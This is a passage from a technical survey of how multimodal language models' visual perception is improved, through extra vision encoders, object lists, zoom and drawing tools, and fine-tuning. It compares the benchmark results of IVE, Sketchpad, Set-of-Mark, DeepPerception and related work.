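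This argument is plausible but indirect. It shows that captions omit things, but not that the encoder's vectors omit them too. Many other captions mention cars, so an encoder trained on billions of pictures is likely to learn what cars look like. It is more likely to lose details that captions rarely mention, such as exact positions.

### A cat in a bear costume

The paper follows one picture through the system. The picture shows a cat in a blue bear costume sitting on a couch with a plate of cookies, under the words "Another wild Saturday night". The user asks for a description.

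Three encoders process the picture at different sizes:

| Purpose | Encoder | What it originally learned to do | Image size in pixels | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | EVA-CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 448 × 448 | 32 |
| Fine detail | VQGAN | Compress a picture so that a decoder can rebuild it | 256 × 256 | 32 |
| Documents | Pix2Struct | Parse screenshots | 1,024 × 1,024 | 64 |

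Training pushes the fine-detail encoder to record things that captions omit, because the decoder can't rebuild the costume in the right shade of blue without them. The document encoder's role is to capture lettering and layout.

As in Flamingo, a small attention network condenses each encoder's output into a fixed number of vectors. Each set then passes through its own projection layer, and IVE places the three sets end to end:

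image tokens = [P₁(meaning); P₂(detail); P₃(document)],

where each P is a projection layer. The language model receives 128 image tokens and can attend to any of them.

IVE's other remedy is to have three outside programs produce a written list of what is in the picture. RAM names the objects, GroundingDINO (the detector from the Roboflow experiments) locates them, and EasyOCR reads any text. For the cat picture, the list includes a cat, a couch, a plate and a chocolate chip cookie, each with its position.

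The cat's entry is "cat [0.05, 0.03, 0.3, 0.27]", where the numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box as fractions of the picture's width and height. A template puts the list and the recognised text into the prompt, describes the objects as "possible", and includes an instruction to combine everything when answering. For charts and documents, a filter removes the objects and leaves the text, because detectors are usually useless on such images.

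The model replies that a cat in a blue bear costume is holding a plate of cookies and appears to be sitting on a couch, and it quotes the caption. The costume isn't in the part of the list that the paper prints, so that detail probably came from the encoders. The boxes are rough. The cat's box ends 27% of the way down the image, but the box for the plate it is holding starts at 41%, so the cat's box can't contain the whole animal. The couch's box covers the entire picture.

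IVE changes an existing language model, LLaMA2-chat 7B, through additional training. He and colleagues first trained the parts that connect the meaning encoder to the language model, using about 300 million image-text pairs. They then added the other two encoders and trained all the condensing networks and projection layers, along with LoRA additions to the language model. The encoders stayed fixed. The 2024 version of the paper lists about 7.6 million examples for this second stage. IVE has 979 million more parameters than a version with only the meaning encoder.

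### What the encoders and the list each added

To test the two remedies separately, He and colleagues trained versions of the model with different parts. The column marked "list when answering" gives the results when the model received the list without having trained on such lists.

| Benchmark | Meaning encoder only | Three encoders | Plus list when answering | Plus list in training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
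| VQAv2 (photographs) | 75.6 | 77.2 | 76.2 | 78.8 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 57.3 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 56.3 | 59.9 | 60.4 | 62.0 |
| OCRVQA (text in images) | 67.5 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 58.7 | 61.8 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| WTQ (tables) | 27.1 | 27.9 | 28.6 | 29.8 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 60.2 | 62.3 | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The two extra encoders added 2.1 points on average, and the list added another 2.0 when the model had been trained with it. The encoders helped most with text in photographs and with charts. The list also helped most with charts. For charts it contained only recognised text, so that gain came from the text reader, not the object detector.

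When the model had not been trained with the list, adding it lowered the scores on VQAv2 and OK-VQA and raised the others slightly. The difference was larger on the position questions in the MME benchmark, which He and colleagues report in the 2024 version. The model scored 75.0 with the three encoders alone, 71.3 when the list was added only at answer time, and 85.5 when it was also used in training. That is a large gain on a mostly perceptual task, but the list includes coordinates, so the model may not have to judge position itself.

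Training seems to help mainly because the list contains errors. When He and colleagues replaced the detected objects with the true ones in a separate VQAv2 experiment, the score rose from 81.3 to 82.9 without any training on lists. Training added only another half a point, but with the real detectors it turned a loss of one point into a gain of 1.6. So the model probably learned when to distrust the list. The experiment also suggests a limit to this approach, since even with training, the true objects raised the score by only 2.1 points. Most of the remaining errors must have another cause or concern things that the list doesn't record.

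The gain from the encoders is harder to interpret. Adding two of them raised the number of image tokens from 32 to 128, and the document encoder also received a much larger image. The extra tokens and higher resolution could explain some of the improvement. Condensing a whole picture into 32 vectors must discard detail (the original DeepStack used 576 for a smaller image), so some information may be lost after the caption-trained encoder has captured it. A fairer comparison would add a second caption-trained encoder with the same number of extra tokens and the same resolution.

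In the paper's main comparison, IVE scored 0.5 to 2.9 points higher than the other models on five of the seven benchmarks. Although He and colleagues call these "direct-transfer" results, the training mixture included data from all seven benchmarks. The other models also differed in their training data, so the lead can't be attributed to the specialists alone. Further training on VQAv2 raised IVE's score on that benchmark by another 5.2 points, more than the 3.2 points that all the specialist parts combined had added.

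The MME results are odd for a system designed to improve perception. IVE scored 1,455.6 on the perception part, below LLaVA-1.5 (1,510.7) and Qwen-VL-Chat (1,487.6), which each have a single encoder. It did best on the cognition part.

In *Rethinking Visual Prompting for Multimodal Large Language Models with External Knowledge*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) tried a similar written list with a smaller model, Mipha-3B, which they also fine-tuned to use it. Scores rose from 81.3 to 81.6 on VQAv2 and from 56.6 to 57.8 on TextVQA. The score on GQA, which asks about objects and how they relate, fell from 63.9 to 62.6, even though a list of objects and coordinates ought to help with such questions if the model can use it.

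Lin and colleagues argue that a multimodal model often can't use specialist models' findings when they are given as a written list with coordinates, because it has to learn which numbers go with which part of the image. They instead take the name of the object at each pixel, such as "cat", and turn it into a vector. A small network shrinks the resulting map of vectors to match the image tokens, and the system combines the two. Each image token then contains the label for its own part of the picture, so the model doesn't have to interpret coordinates. They report that this works much better than the written list.

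### Other ways to use specialist models

MoAI uses ordinary vision models much as IVE does for its list. Sun and colleagues explain that MoAI turns the vision models' results into words, then compresses the words before passing them to the language model. This saves space in the prompt, but a user can no longer read exactly what the language model received.

Eagle-X5, a version of Eagle, has five encoders (EVA-02, ConvNeXt, Pix2Struct, CLIP and SAM), while Cambrian-1 has four (ConvNeXt, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP). Both merge the encoders' vectors before projecting them into the form the language model takes as input, whereas IVE projects each encoder's vectors separately and keeps the sets apart.

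Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DenseFusion-1M*, used specialist models only to create training data. Detailed captions were scarce, so they had GPT-4V write better ones for 100,000 pictures. They gave it each picture's original web caption and the output of a tagging model, two object detectors and text-recognition models. One detector covered a fixed set of common objects, and the other looked for whatever the tagging model had named. They favoured small objects when selecting detections, because general models tend to notice the large ones.

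GPT-4V was too expensive to use on a million pictures, so Li and colleagues used its 100,000 captions to train a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA model to write captions. Like GPT-4V, this model received the specialists' output. It wrote a million captions, averaging 190 words each. A multimodal model trained on these captions needs no detector or extra encoder when it answers a question. Li and colleagues report that such a model beat existing ones on ten benchmarks, with the clearest gains in reading text and in high-resolution images. GPT-4V's ability probably accounts for part of that improvement.

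This approach is also based on the view that captions leave out too much, but it uses the specialist models once, before training, to improve the captions. If better captions are enough, users don't have to run the specialists on every picture.

### Switching off the extra encoders

A simple way to find out whether a system needs all its encoders is to switch some of them off. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, replaced the output of chosen encoders with zeros and tried every combination. These are some of the results, with the encoders that remained:

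| System | Encoders left on | Overall score | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle-X5 7B | All five | 64.9 | 66.6 |
| Eagle-X5 7B | EVA-02, ConvNeXt, Pix2Struct | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Eagle-X5 7B | EVA-02, ConvNeXt | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| Eagle-X5 7B | EVA-02 | 46.5 | 10.7 |
| Cambrian-1 8B | All four | 63.0 | 70.1 |
| Cambrian-1 8B | ConvNeXt, DINOv2, CLIP | 65.3 | 68.0 |
| Cambrian-1 8B | ConvNeXt | 56.8 | 60.6 |

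Eagle-X5 lost 3.8% of its score with three of its five encoders turned off. Cambrian-1 did best without its SigLIP encoder, scoring 3.6% higher than the full system. Both figures are for the best combination of encoders, which the researchers chose using the same benchmarks, so they slightly overstate how well the reduced models perform.

Wang and colleagues measure what each encoder contributes with

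u = (score with all encoders − score without this one) / score with all encoders.

A negative value means the system does better without the encoder. On questions that depend mostly on perception, Cambrian-1 scored 56.65 with SigLIP and 65.81 without it, so SigLIP's value was (56.65 − 65.81) / 56.65, or −16%. Wang and colleagues suggest that SigLIP added conflicting signals that the system couldn't reconcile.

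They also conclude that encoders specialise, because text reading often depended on a single one. In Eagle-X4, a four-encoder relative of Eagle-X5, turning off EVA-02 removed 93% of the score on text and charts. But turning off an encoder meant replacing its output with zeros, an unusual input that can disrupt a model in other ways. When only EVA-02 remained on, Eagle-X4's TextVQA score fell from 66.3 to 10.7, but it was 66.0 when Wang and colleagues replaced the other encoders' output with its average value instead of zeros. EVA-02 evidently supplied nearly everything the system needed to read that text, and the zeros caused the drop. The encoders may therefore overlap more than the main results suggest, and some of the apparent specialisation may be an artefact.

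Switching an encoder off after training doesn't show how well the system would have done if it had never had that encoder. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of Eagle with two encoders instead of five. It trained 1.53 times as fast and kept 94% of the five-encoder version's performance, a loss of roughly four points. That is a good trade for many purposes, but the other three encoders did improve performance.

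The study did not test IVE, whose encoder for fine detail differs more from CLIP than most of the encoders it tested. It did test Eagle-X5, which uses the same document encoder as IVE, Pix2Struct. With CLIP and SAM already off, turning off Pix2Struct lowered Eagle-X5's score on text and charts by four points and its overall score by less than two. IVE's own results also suggest a modest benefit, mostly for text.

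### Information that is present but unused

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found that a better encoder often doesn't produce a better multimodal model, even if caption-trained encoders lose too much visual information. The study compared each complete model with its own encoder on tasks that require little besides perception.

In one task, a dot marks a spot in a photograph, and four lettered dots appear in a second photograph of the same scene, taken from another angle or in different light. The model has to choose the lettered dot that marks the same spot. To test the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues compared its vector at the first dot with its vectors at the other four and picked the most similar. This comparison needs no training, so a correct answer means the information is easy to get from the vectors. Only the depth task required training an extra component.

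The table compares CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions. Each complete model used its encoder unchanged.

| Task | Guessing | CLIP alone | Complete model with CLIP | DINOv2 alone | Complete model with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same spot in two photographs | 25% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
| Same part of two similar objects | 25% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 53.6% | 22.5% |
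| Parts with the same use, such as handles | 25% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Nearer of two objects | 50% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
| Matching art style | 50% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Odd object out | 25–33% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 59.8% | 31.5% |

The columns for the encoders alone partly support He and colleagues. CLIP's vectors matched spots correctly much less often than DINOv2's, as one would expect if training on captions loses fine detail. But the complete models did no better with DINOv2 than with CLIP, and both scored below chance, so the language model wasn't using even the detail that CLIP had kept.

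Fu and colleagues then looked for the point of failure. The vectors still contained most of the relevant information after the projector and through most of the language model's layers. Adding vectors trained on 1,000 solved examples to the prompt barely helped. They also trained the same number of weights in the encoder, the projector or the language model, using 5,000 examples of a task. Training the language model generally helped most, and afterwards it attended more to the marked dots.

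The untrained models also chose much the same mix of letters when the image was blank. This resembles the leg-counting errors, in which models gave the usual number of legs even though the encoder seemed to have captured the extra one.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the encoder test supplies the dots' positions and a rule for comparing them, while the complete models have to find the dots, read their letters and work out what to compare. Some of their errors may come from those extra steps. The models in the table are also fairly basic, although Fu and colleagues found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained together with the rest of the model.

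Later studies have found the same pattern. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that models were bad at judging the slant of a textured surface without training on the task, but that a simple classifier could use the vision encoder's output to tell which way a surface curved with 96% accuracy. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the information needed to outline objects builds up over the first two thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply.

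Drawing a model's attention to information it already has can also improve its answers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the image regions the model's deep layers attend to and highlights them. The method raised accuracy for LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training.

Language models can even partly make up for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) limited how much the vectors in three CLIP-based models could draw on the rest of the image. The language model largely recovered the lost performance.

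### Telling the two diagnoses apart

Fu and colleagues argue that adding encoders is unlikely to fix the underlying problem. IVE's gains don't refute them, because the training that added the specialists also changed the language model. The benefit of the written list doesn't show whether they are right either, because the list would help whether the encoder lost the cookies on the cat's plate or recorded them in a form that the language model didn't use. In the second case, the list helps by putting the cookies into words, which the language model handles well. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models compare images best when they can attach a clear name to what they are comparing, and that teaching them made-up names for unfamiliar things also helped.

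A better test would be to train a small detector on the fixed vectors from the model's own encoder and give the language model its list of detections as text. If this list helped as much as GroundingDINO's, the encoder must have kept the information. If only GroundingDINO's list helped, the information was probably missing, or at least hard to extract.

To test why an extra encoder helps, researchers could sort questions by whether a simple classifier can predict the answer from the original encoder's vectors. They would then train the language model with and without a specialist encoder, keeping the resolution and number of tokens the same. If the original encoder loses the needed information, the specialist should help mainly on questions where the classifier failed. If the language model isn't using information already in those vectors, training it without the specialist should produce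 most of the gain on questions where the classifier succeeded.

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that such classifiers can overstate how much a model relies on an image unless researchers also test them with the image removed. The classifiers can also miss information that is present. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) used them to look for the answers to spatial questions in 14 fixed encoders, and retrained each classifier 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure chance performance. The paper cautions that even a score near chance doesn't prove the information is absent, because the vectors were averaged across the image.

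Both diagnoses are probably right for some tasks. IVE's extra encoders helped most with small text, which can easily disappear at low resolution. Errors in matching spots and judging depth seem to arise later, inside the language model.

Several leading open models in 2026 use a single vision encoder. Qwen3-VL has one, and *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* lists one each for Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The models that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch have none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their designs for outsiders to know what their newest models use. A 2026 survey by Sun and colleagues places IVE, Eagle and MoAI in the earliest of five overlapping stages of research on perception. A later stage includes systems that call specialist models only when a question requires them.

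## Letting an unchanged model use vision tools while it answers

IVE runs its specialist programs on every picture, whatever the question, and its developers had to train the language model to use the results well. Researchers have also given the output of specialist vision models to general models such as GPT-4V and GPT-4o without changing the general models' weights. At first they ran the specialist models before asking the question. Later they let the general model choose a tool, look at the result and then choose another.

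### Numbers painted on the image

GPT-4V could describe a scene well but was poor at stating where things were. When a user asked for a box around an object, the coordinates it gave were usually wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worked around this in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*. A segmentation model first outlines the separate regions of the image. A program then paints a number on each region and gives GPT-4V the numbered picture. If the user asks for the laptop behind the beer bottle, GPT-4V answers "6", and the program looks up the outline of region 6.

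To avoid putting numbers on the wrong objects, the program starts with the smallest regions and places each number at the point farthest from the region's edges. In one picture, the number for a backpack still landed on the upper body of the person wearing it, and GPT-4V gave that number for the person.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on RefCOCOg, where each question describes one object in a photograph. GPT-4V located 25.7% of the objects when it had to give coordinates and 86.4% when it could pick a number. The test had only 177 objects in 100 images because the researchers had to enter everything by hand in ChatGPT. Even so, the 60-point difference is far too large to be chance.

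A likely reason is that giving coordinates requires the model to turn a position into digits, with nothing in the picture to show which digits are right. If a number is painted at that position, the model only has to read it, and GPT-4V was good at reading text in images. Yang and colleagues call the full explanation a mystery, but they suspect that GPT-4V had learned from labelled figures in publications. Two open models of the time, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could hardly interpret the marks.

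Much of the improvement came from the segmentation model, which had already outlined the objects, so GPT-4V only had to choose among them. The result therefore shows that GPT-4V could recognise the right object, but not that it had become better at measuring positions.

### Drawing on the picture and looking again

Set-of-Mark treats every image the same way. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Sketchpad*, let the model decide what to draw. Their prompt describes each available tool and includes six worked examples. GPT-4o writes a short plan and some Python code that calls the tools, and a separate program runs the code and adds the resulting images and text to the prompt. GPT-4o then either writes more code or answers. In symbols,

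cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, pₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁),

where cₜ is everything in the prompt at step t, pₜ is the plan, aₜ is the code and oₜ₊₁ is the result. The original image and all earlier drawings stay in the prompt, and the weights never change.

For questions about photographs, the tools are:

- **Detection:** GroundingDINO draws numbered boxes around objects that match a short phrase.
- **Segmentation:** two models outline regions, which a program colours and numbers as in Set-of-Mark.
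- **Depth estimation:** a model called DepthAnything produces a map in which nearer things have warmer colours.
- **Sliding-window search:** a program cuts the image into 16 overlapping windows and runs the detector on each one.
- **Cropping and overlaying:** simple functions enlarge part of an image or lay one image over another.

V*Bench, a benchmark about small items in images, includes the question "Is the red balloon above or below the white balloon?" GPT-4o first ran the detector with the phrases "red balloon" and "white balloon". The detector returned the image without boxes on the balloons. GPT-4o noted this and switched to the sliding-window search, which returned several enlarged patches. Both balloons were visible in the fourth and fifth patches, and GPT-4o correctly answered that the red one was below.

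The change of plan was sensible, but the prompt had suggested it. According to the description of the sliding-window tool, it should be used when ordinary detection fails, usually because the object is too small to detect. GPT-4o made the final judgement itself, from a larger view of the balloons.

These are the accuracy scores on all seven vision tasks:

| Task | Questions | GPT-4 Turbo | With Sketchpad | GPT-4o | With Sketchpad |
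|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small items (V*Bench) | 257 | 52.5 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 80.3 |
| Details that CLIP-style encoders miss (MMVP) | 300 | 71.0 | 73.3 | 85.3 | 86.3 |
| Which point is nearer | 124 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 83.9 |
| Spatial relations | 143 | 68.5 | 80.4 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 150 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| Same spot in two photographs | 172 | 48.8 | 52.3 | 73.3 | 80.8 |
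| Matching parts of two objects | 139 | 30.9 | 42.4 | 48.6 | 58.3 |

GPT-4o gained 8.6 points on average and GPT-4 Turbo gained 7.7. Some of the tests are small, so GPT-4o's 12-point gain on depth represents 15 more correct answers, and its gain on MMVP represents three more.

The tools help in different ways on different tasks. With the balloons, they gave GPT-4o a better view. On depth questions, the specialist model handles most of the perception, and GPT-4o only has to compare two colours on the map. That comparison still takes some skill, since GPT-4 Turbo gained only 2.4 points with the same tool.

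### Which tools helped

Hu and colleagues counted how often the models used each tool, but did not test the models with individual tools removed. Both models mostly used detection, sliding windows and zooming for small items; depth estimation for depth; and detection and segmentation for spatial relations. GPT-4o used segmentation on 40% of the questions about matching parts of two objects, while GPT-4 Turbo rarely did. Hu and colleagues suggest that this may explain GPT-4o's higher score, although GPT-4o was already 18 points ahead without tools.

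A comparison with simpler methods provides some of the missing evidence. One of these methods, Visprog, has a language model write a complete program of tool calls in advance, with no chance to look at the results and change course. For a fair test, the researchers rebuilt it with the same GPT-4 models. These are GPT-4o's scores:

| Method | V*Bench | Spatial relations | Depth | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
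| No tools | 66.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| Set-of-Mark image only | 49.0 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 70.7 |
| Set-of-Mark image and original | 68.1 | 82.5 | 75.0 | 84.0 |
| Visprog | 32.4 | 37.8 | 46.8 | 17.3 |
| Sketchpad | 80.3 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 86.3 |

On spatial relations, numbered regions alone did slightly better than the full Sketchpad, so the other tools probably added nothing there. On small items, giving the model only the marked image cut accuracy by 17 points, presumably because the marks covered what the question was about. Adding the original image brought accuracy to just two points above the score without tools. Sketchpad's much larger gain on this task must therefore come from something other than numbered regions, most likely searching and zooming.

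### Drawing mathematics

Sketchpad also raised GPT-4o's scores on seven mathematical tasks by an average of about 12 points. In these tasks, the model draws by writing code rather than using specialist vision models. It plots a function, draws a network from a table of its connections, or sets up a chessboard from written notation. For geometry, it receives a diagram and the code that drew it, and can add lines by editing the code.

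GPT-4o improved most on maximum flow, the task of finding how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. Its accuracy there rose from 25.0% to 66.3%, compared with a rise from 62.5% to 66.7% on geometry. GPT-4 Turbo improved on six of the seven tasks but got worse at classifying functions as even, odd or neither, where its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.5%.

Most of this improvement can't come from perceiving the question better, because most of the questions don't need a picture. It's also unclear whether the drawings were responsible, because networkx, the Python package for drawing networks, can also calculate maximum flow. A model that can run code might therefore not need to look at anything. Testing a version of GPT-4o that could run code but not view the drawings would show whether the drawings helped.

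Hu and colleagues tested the drawings separately by giving GPT-4o's last drawing for each problem to two LLaVA-NeXT models. The 34-billion-parameter version went from 0.8% to 14.1% on maximum flow and from 26.1% to 28.3% on geometry. The 13-billion-parameter version improved greatly at naming the winner of a chess game, from 5.8% to 36.7%, but not at judging whether a function was convex. A finished drawing can evidently help, though usually less than the whole process helped GPT-4o.

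*Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (2025) used Sketchpad for its experiments because models that generate pictures directly could not draw fine detail well enough.

### Written notes and "look carefully"

A simpler approach is to write down what the image shows or ask the model to look carefully. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VTPerception-R1*, compared these options on unchanged 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. In one condition, they added written notes about the image to the question. In another, the prompt told the model to describe the relevant visual information before answering. The simplest prompt only told it to "carefully observe the image", or the image and the text.

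| Model and prompt | MathVista | MMMU | EMMA | OlympiaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **32B**, ordinary prompt | 71.1 | 60.6 | 30.9 | 16.7 |
| Notes supplied | 73.3 | 62.3 | 32.0 | 18.4 |
| Describe the image first | 71.4 | 61.3 | 31.7 | 16.7 |
| Observe the image carefully | 70.4 | 60.7 | 30.4 | 17.9 |
| Observe image and text carefully | 70.6 | 60.4 | 30.7 | 17.9 |
| **7B**, ordinary prompt | 61.7 | 46.9 | 27.7 | 7.0 |
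| Notes supplied | 62.3 | 48.3 | 28.4 | 7.6 |
| Describe the image first | 62.0 | 44.0 | 27.6 | 6.2 |
| Observe the image carefully | 61.9 | 47.7 | 28.0 | 7.2 |
| Observe image and text carefully | 62.3 | 48.1 | 28.3 | 7.1 |

The notes raised every score, by an average of 1.7 points for the 32B model and 0.8 for the 7B model. The larger model gained more on all four benchmarks, although according to the paper's summary, such help matters most for smaller models. The larger model's greater gain makes sense if these questions also require difficult reasoning, since a model that can't do the reasoning benefits little from an accurate description.

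For the 32B model, the instruction to look carefully made almost no difference on average. For the 7B model, telling it to observe both image and text worked nearly as well as the notes. Most of these differences are small, though. On the 600 OlympiaBench questions the researchers used, the 7B model answered three or four more correctly with the notes.

Asking the 7B model for its own description lowered its MMMU score by almost three points. Ding and colleagues think that smaller models make mistakes in their descriptions and then reason from those mistakes. An accurate supplied note avoids this, but it also identifies which details matter, so part of its benefit may not come from better perception.

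All these scores come from prompting alone. They don't include results from the training method the paper is named after, which came afterwards.

### Cropping and zooming during reasoning

In 2025, cropping and zooming became part of how commercial models reason. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes how o3 and o4-mini crop, enlarge and rotate a user's image partway through their reasoning, without calling separate vision models. OpenAI reached 95.7% on V*Bench with this approach. Less than a year earlier, GPT-4o with Sketchpad had scored 80.3%, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of zooming.

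Google's Agentic Vision works much like Sketchpad. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, runs Python code on the image and examines the result. For example, to count the fingers on a hand, it draws a box and a number on each finger. Google reports that turning on code execution improves results by 5% to 10% on most vision benchmarks.

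Google trained Gemini 3 Flash to zoom in on fine detail without being asked, but as of the January 2026 announcement, the model still needed a prompt to rotate an image. In Sketchpad, by contrast, GPT-4o learned about the tools only from the prompt. Using Gemini doesn't change its weights, but part of the gain comes from Google's earlier training.

*Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025) provides a clearer comparison for Anthropic's models. The developer defines a single tool in the request. Claude gives the pixel coordinates of a rectangle's corners, and the tool crops that area from the original image, enlarges it and returns it.

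In one example, Claude has to tell which of two lines on a six-line chart is higher in a particular month, when they are about eight pixels apart. Claude processes images in patches 28 pixels wide, so the gap takes up less than a third of a patch. If Claude zooms in on an area a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the chart, the tool enlarges it more than seven times, making the gap about two patches wide. Claude chose the wrong line in 36 of 40 attempts without the tool and the right line in all 40 with it.

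The chart was small enough for Claude to receive at full size, so zooming spread the same pixels over more patches without adding information. Claude then answered correctly with the same weights and no specialist model, which makes this a strong example of better perception without retraining. With larger images, zooming can also add detail, because the tool crops the original instead of the reduced copy that Claude normally receives.

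In July 2026, Anthropic measured the effect of vision tools on Chartography, a benchmark of 100 questions about dense charts. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 29% to 73%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 13% to 44%.

### Wrong detections

A specialist model's errors can also make the general model less accurate. When Yang and colleagues replaced the segmentation model's outlines with correct ones, the average overlap between GPT-4V's chosen region and the true region rose from 75.6% to 90.1%. Faulty outlines therefore accounted for most of the original shortfall from perfect overlap.

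Visprog's low scores may have the same cause, since its programs pass each tool's mistakes on to the next step. But it scored 46.8% on depth questions with two possible answers, slightly worse than guessing, so some of its programs may have failed to return a usable answer.

Sketchpad gives GPT-4o a chance to notice errors, and its prompt includes a warning that the detector may miss objects or label them wrongly. GPT-4o recovered from one such miss in the balloon question. A box around the wrong object may be harder to catch, and Hu and colleagues claim only that the model can do so "in principle". Two people reviewed a sample of GPT-4o's plans for the vision tasks and judged 92.8% of them valid. Most of the errors came from the specialist models or from GPT-4o misreading something simple, rather than bad planning.

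Zooming avoids false detections, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes misinterpret what they see even when they use the tools correctly.

### Cost, and whether stronger models need tools

Every tool call adds text and usually another image to the prompt, and the user waits while the tool runs. A V*Bench question with Sketchpad took about 27,000 tokens and cost 13 cents at 2024 prices. On Chartography, the zoom tool raised the average cost per question from 8 cents to 95 cents for Fable 5, and from 2 cents to 64 cents for Sonnet 5. For both models, each additional correct answer cost about $2.

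Some tool calls are wasted. OpenAI lists redundant tool calls among the limitations of o3 and o4-mini, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's many extra calls on VIALS-AA barely improved its results.

A better general model might make the tools unnecessary, and results on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific figures, partly support this. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, gives Claude Opus 4.8 scores of 80.5% without tools and 89.9% with them. The newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an entry, scored 88.9% without tools and 93.5% with them. The newer generation without tools nearly matched the older model with them. It gained about half as much from tools, but it had fewer errors left to fix, and the tools removed a similar share of them, 41% compared with 48% for Opus 4.8.

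On Chartography, zooming helped the stronger model more, eliminating 62% of Fable 5's errors compared with 36% of Sonnet 5's. GPT-4o likewise gained slightly more from Sketchpad than GPT-4 Turbo did. Stronger models are probably better at deciding where to look and at interpreting the enlarged image.

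## Training models to apply specialist knowledge when they look

Even when a zoom tool enlarges a bird's tail, a model needs information about which tail shape distinguishes one species from another. Clinical guidance in the prompt can supply this kind of information, but it did little for models that couldn't detect the findings it described. Researchers have therefore also changed models' weights, though they disagree about what the models lack. *DeepPerception* (Ma, Ding et al., 2025) argues that a model already has many of the facts but doesn't use them when it processes an image. Other teams blame the vision encoder or a lack of clinical experience.

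### Finding a Boeing 747 among other Boeings

In KVG-Bench, a test by Ma and colleagues, the model gets a specific name and has to draw a box around the matching object. Every picture also contains at least one other object of the same kind, and one picture shows eight different Boeing airliners. The test has 1,336 questions about 531 pictures, in ten categories such as birds, cars and flowers. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true one is at least 50%.

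On KVG-Bench, eleven volunteers with no special expertise scored 56.4%. When they could look up one Wikipedia entry per question, they scored 78.8%. The gain came from knowing what to look for, since their eyesight hadn't changed, although Wikipedia's photographs may have helped them as much as its text. Qwen2-VL 7B, the model that Ma and colleagues went on to train, scored 52.4%, though it scores above 90% on ordinary requests such as "the left dog". Prompting it to reason before answering lowered its KVG-Bench score considerably.

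Few existing pictures showed several similar things with a labelled box around each. Ma and colleagues therefore took labelled photographs of aircraft, cars, reptiles, birds and food, had Qwen2-VL 7B draw the boxes, and combined two to six photographs into each training picture. In manual checks, over 95% of the boxes were right.

The first stage of training used 25,000 worked examples. A larger model, Qwen2-VL 72B, received each picture with the names, the boxes and the correct answer, and explained how someone could reach that answer by comparing visible features. The 7B model then learned to reproduce the reasoning and the box.

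The second stage was reinforcement learning on another 4,000 examples. The model answered each question four times. Each answer earned a reward equal to the overlap between its box and the true one, or nothing if the overlap was too small, plus a reward for correct formatting. The training program then compared the four answers:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

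Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four boxes receive rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0, their values of A are about 1.1, 0.9, −1 and −1. If all four fail, there is no better answer to reinforce. Ma and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the model got right on some tries and wrong on others.

The table separates the five categories used in training from five new ones: dogs, molluscs, mammals, flowers and landmarks.

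| Model or people | Familiar categories | New categories | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 50.4% | 55.3% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuned on correct boxes, no reasoning | 52.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| After worked reasoning | 56.8% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| After both stages (DeepPerception) | 63.1% | 60.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 59.3% | 62.3% | 60.6% |
| People | 57.3% | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| People with one lookup | 78.0% | 79.6% | 78.8% |

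DeepPerception did slightly better overall than a model ten times its size. Reinforcement learning accounts for about five points of its gain, since training on more worked reasoning for the extra examples instead reached only 57.0%. Its scores on four general benchmarks stayed within a point of the original model's.

The model improved by 12.8 points on familiar categories but by only 5.5 points on new ones, or 30 more correct answers out of 544. Twelve of those 30 were about dogs. The training therefore seems to have done more to teach the model about aircraft, cars and the other training subjects than to give it a general habit of using what it knows.

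### Seeing, knowing and guessing

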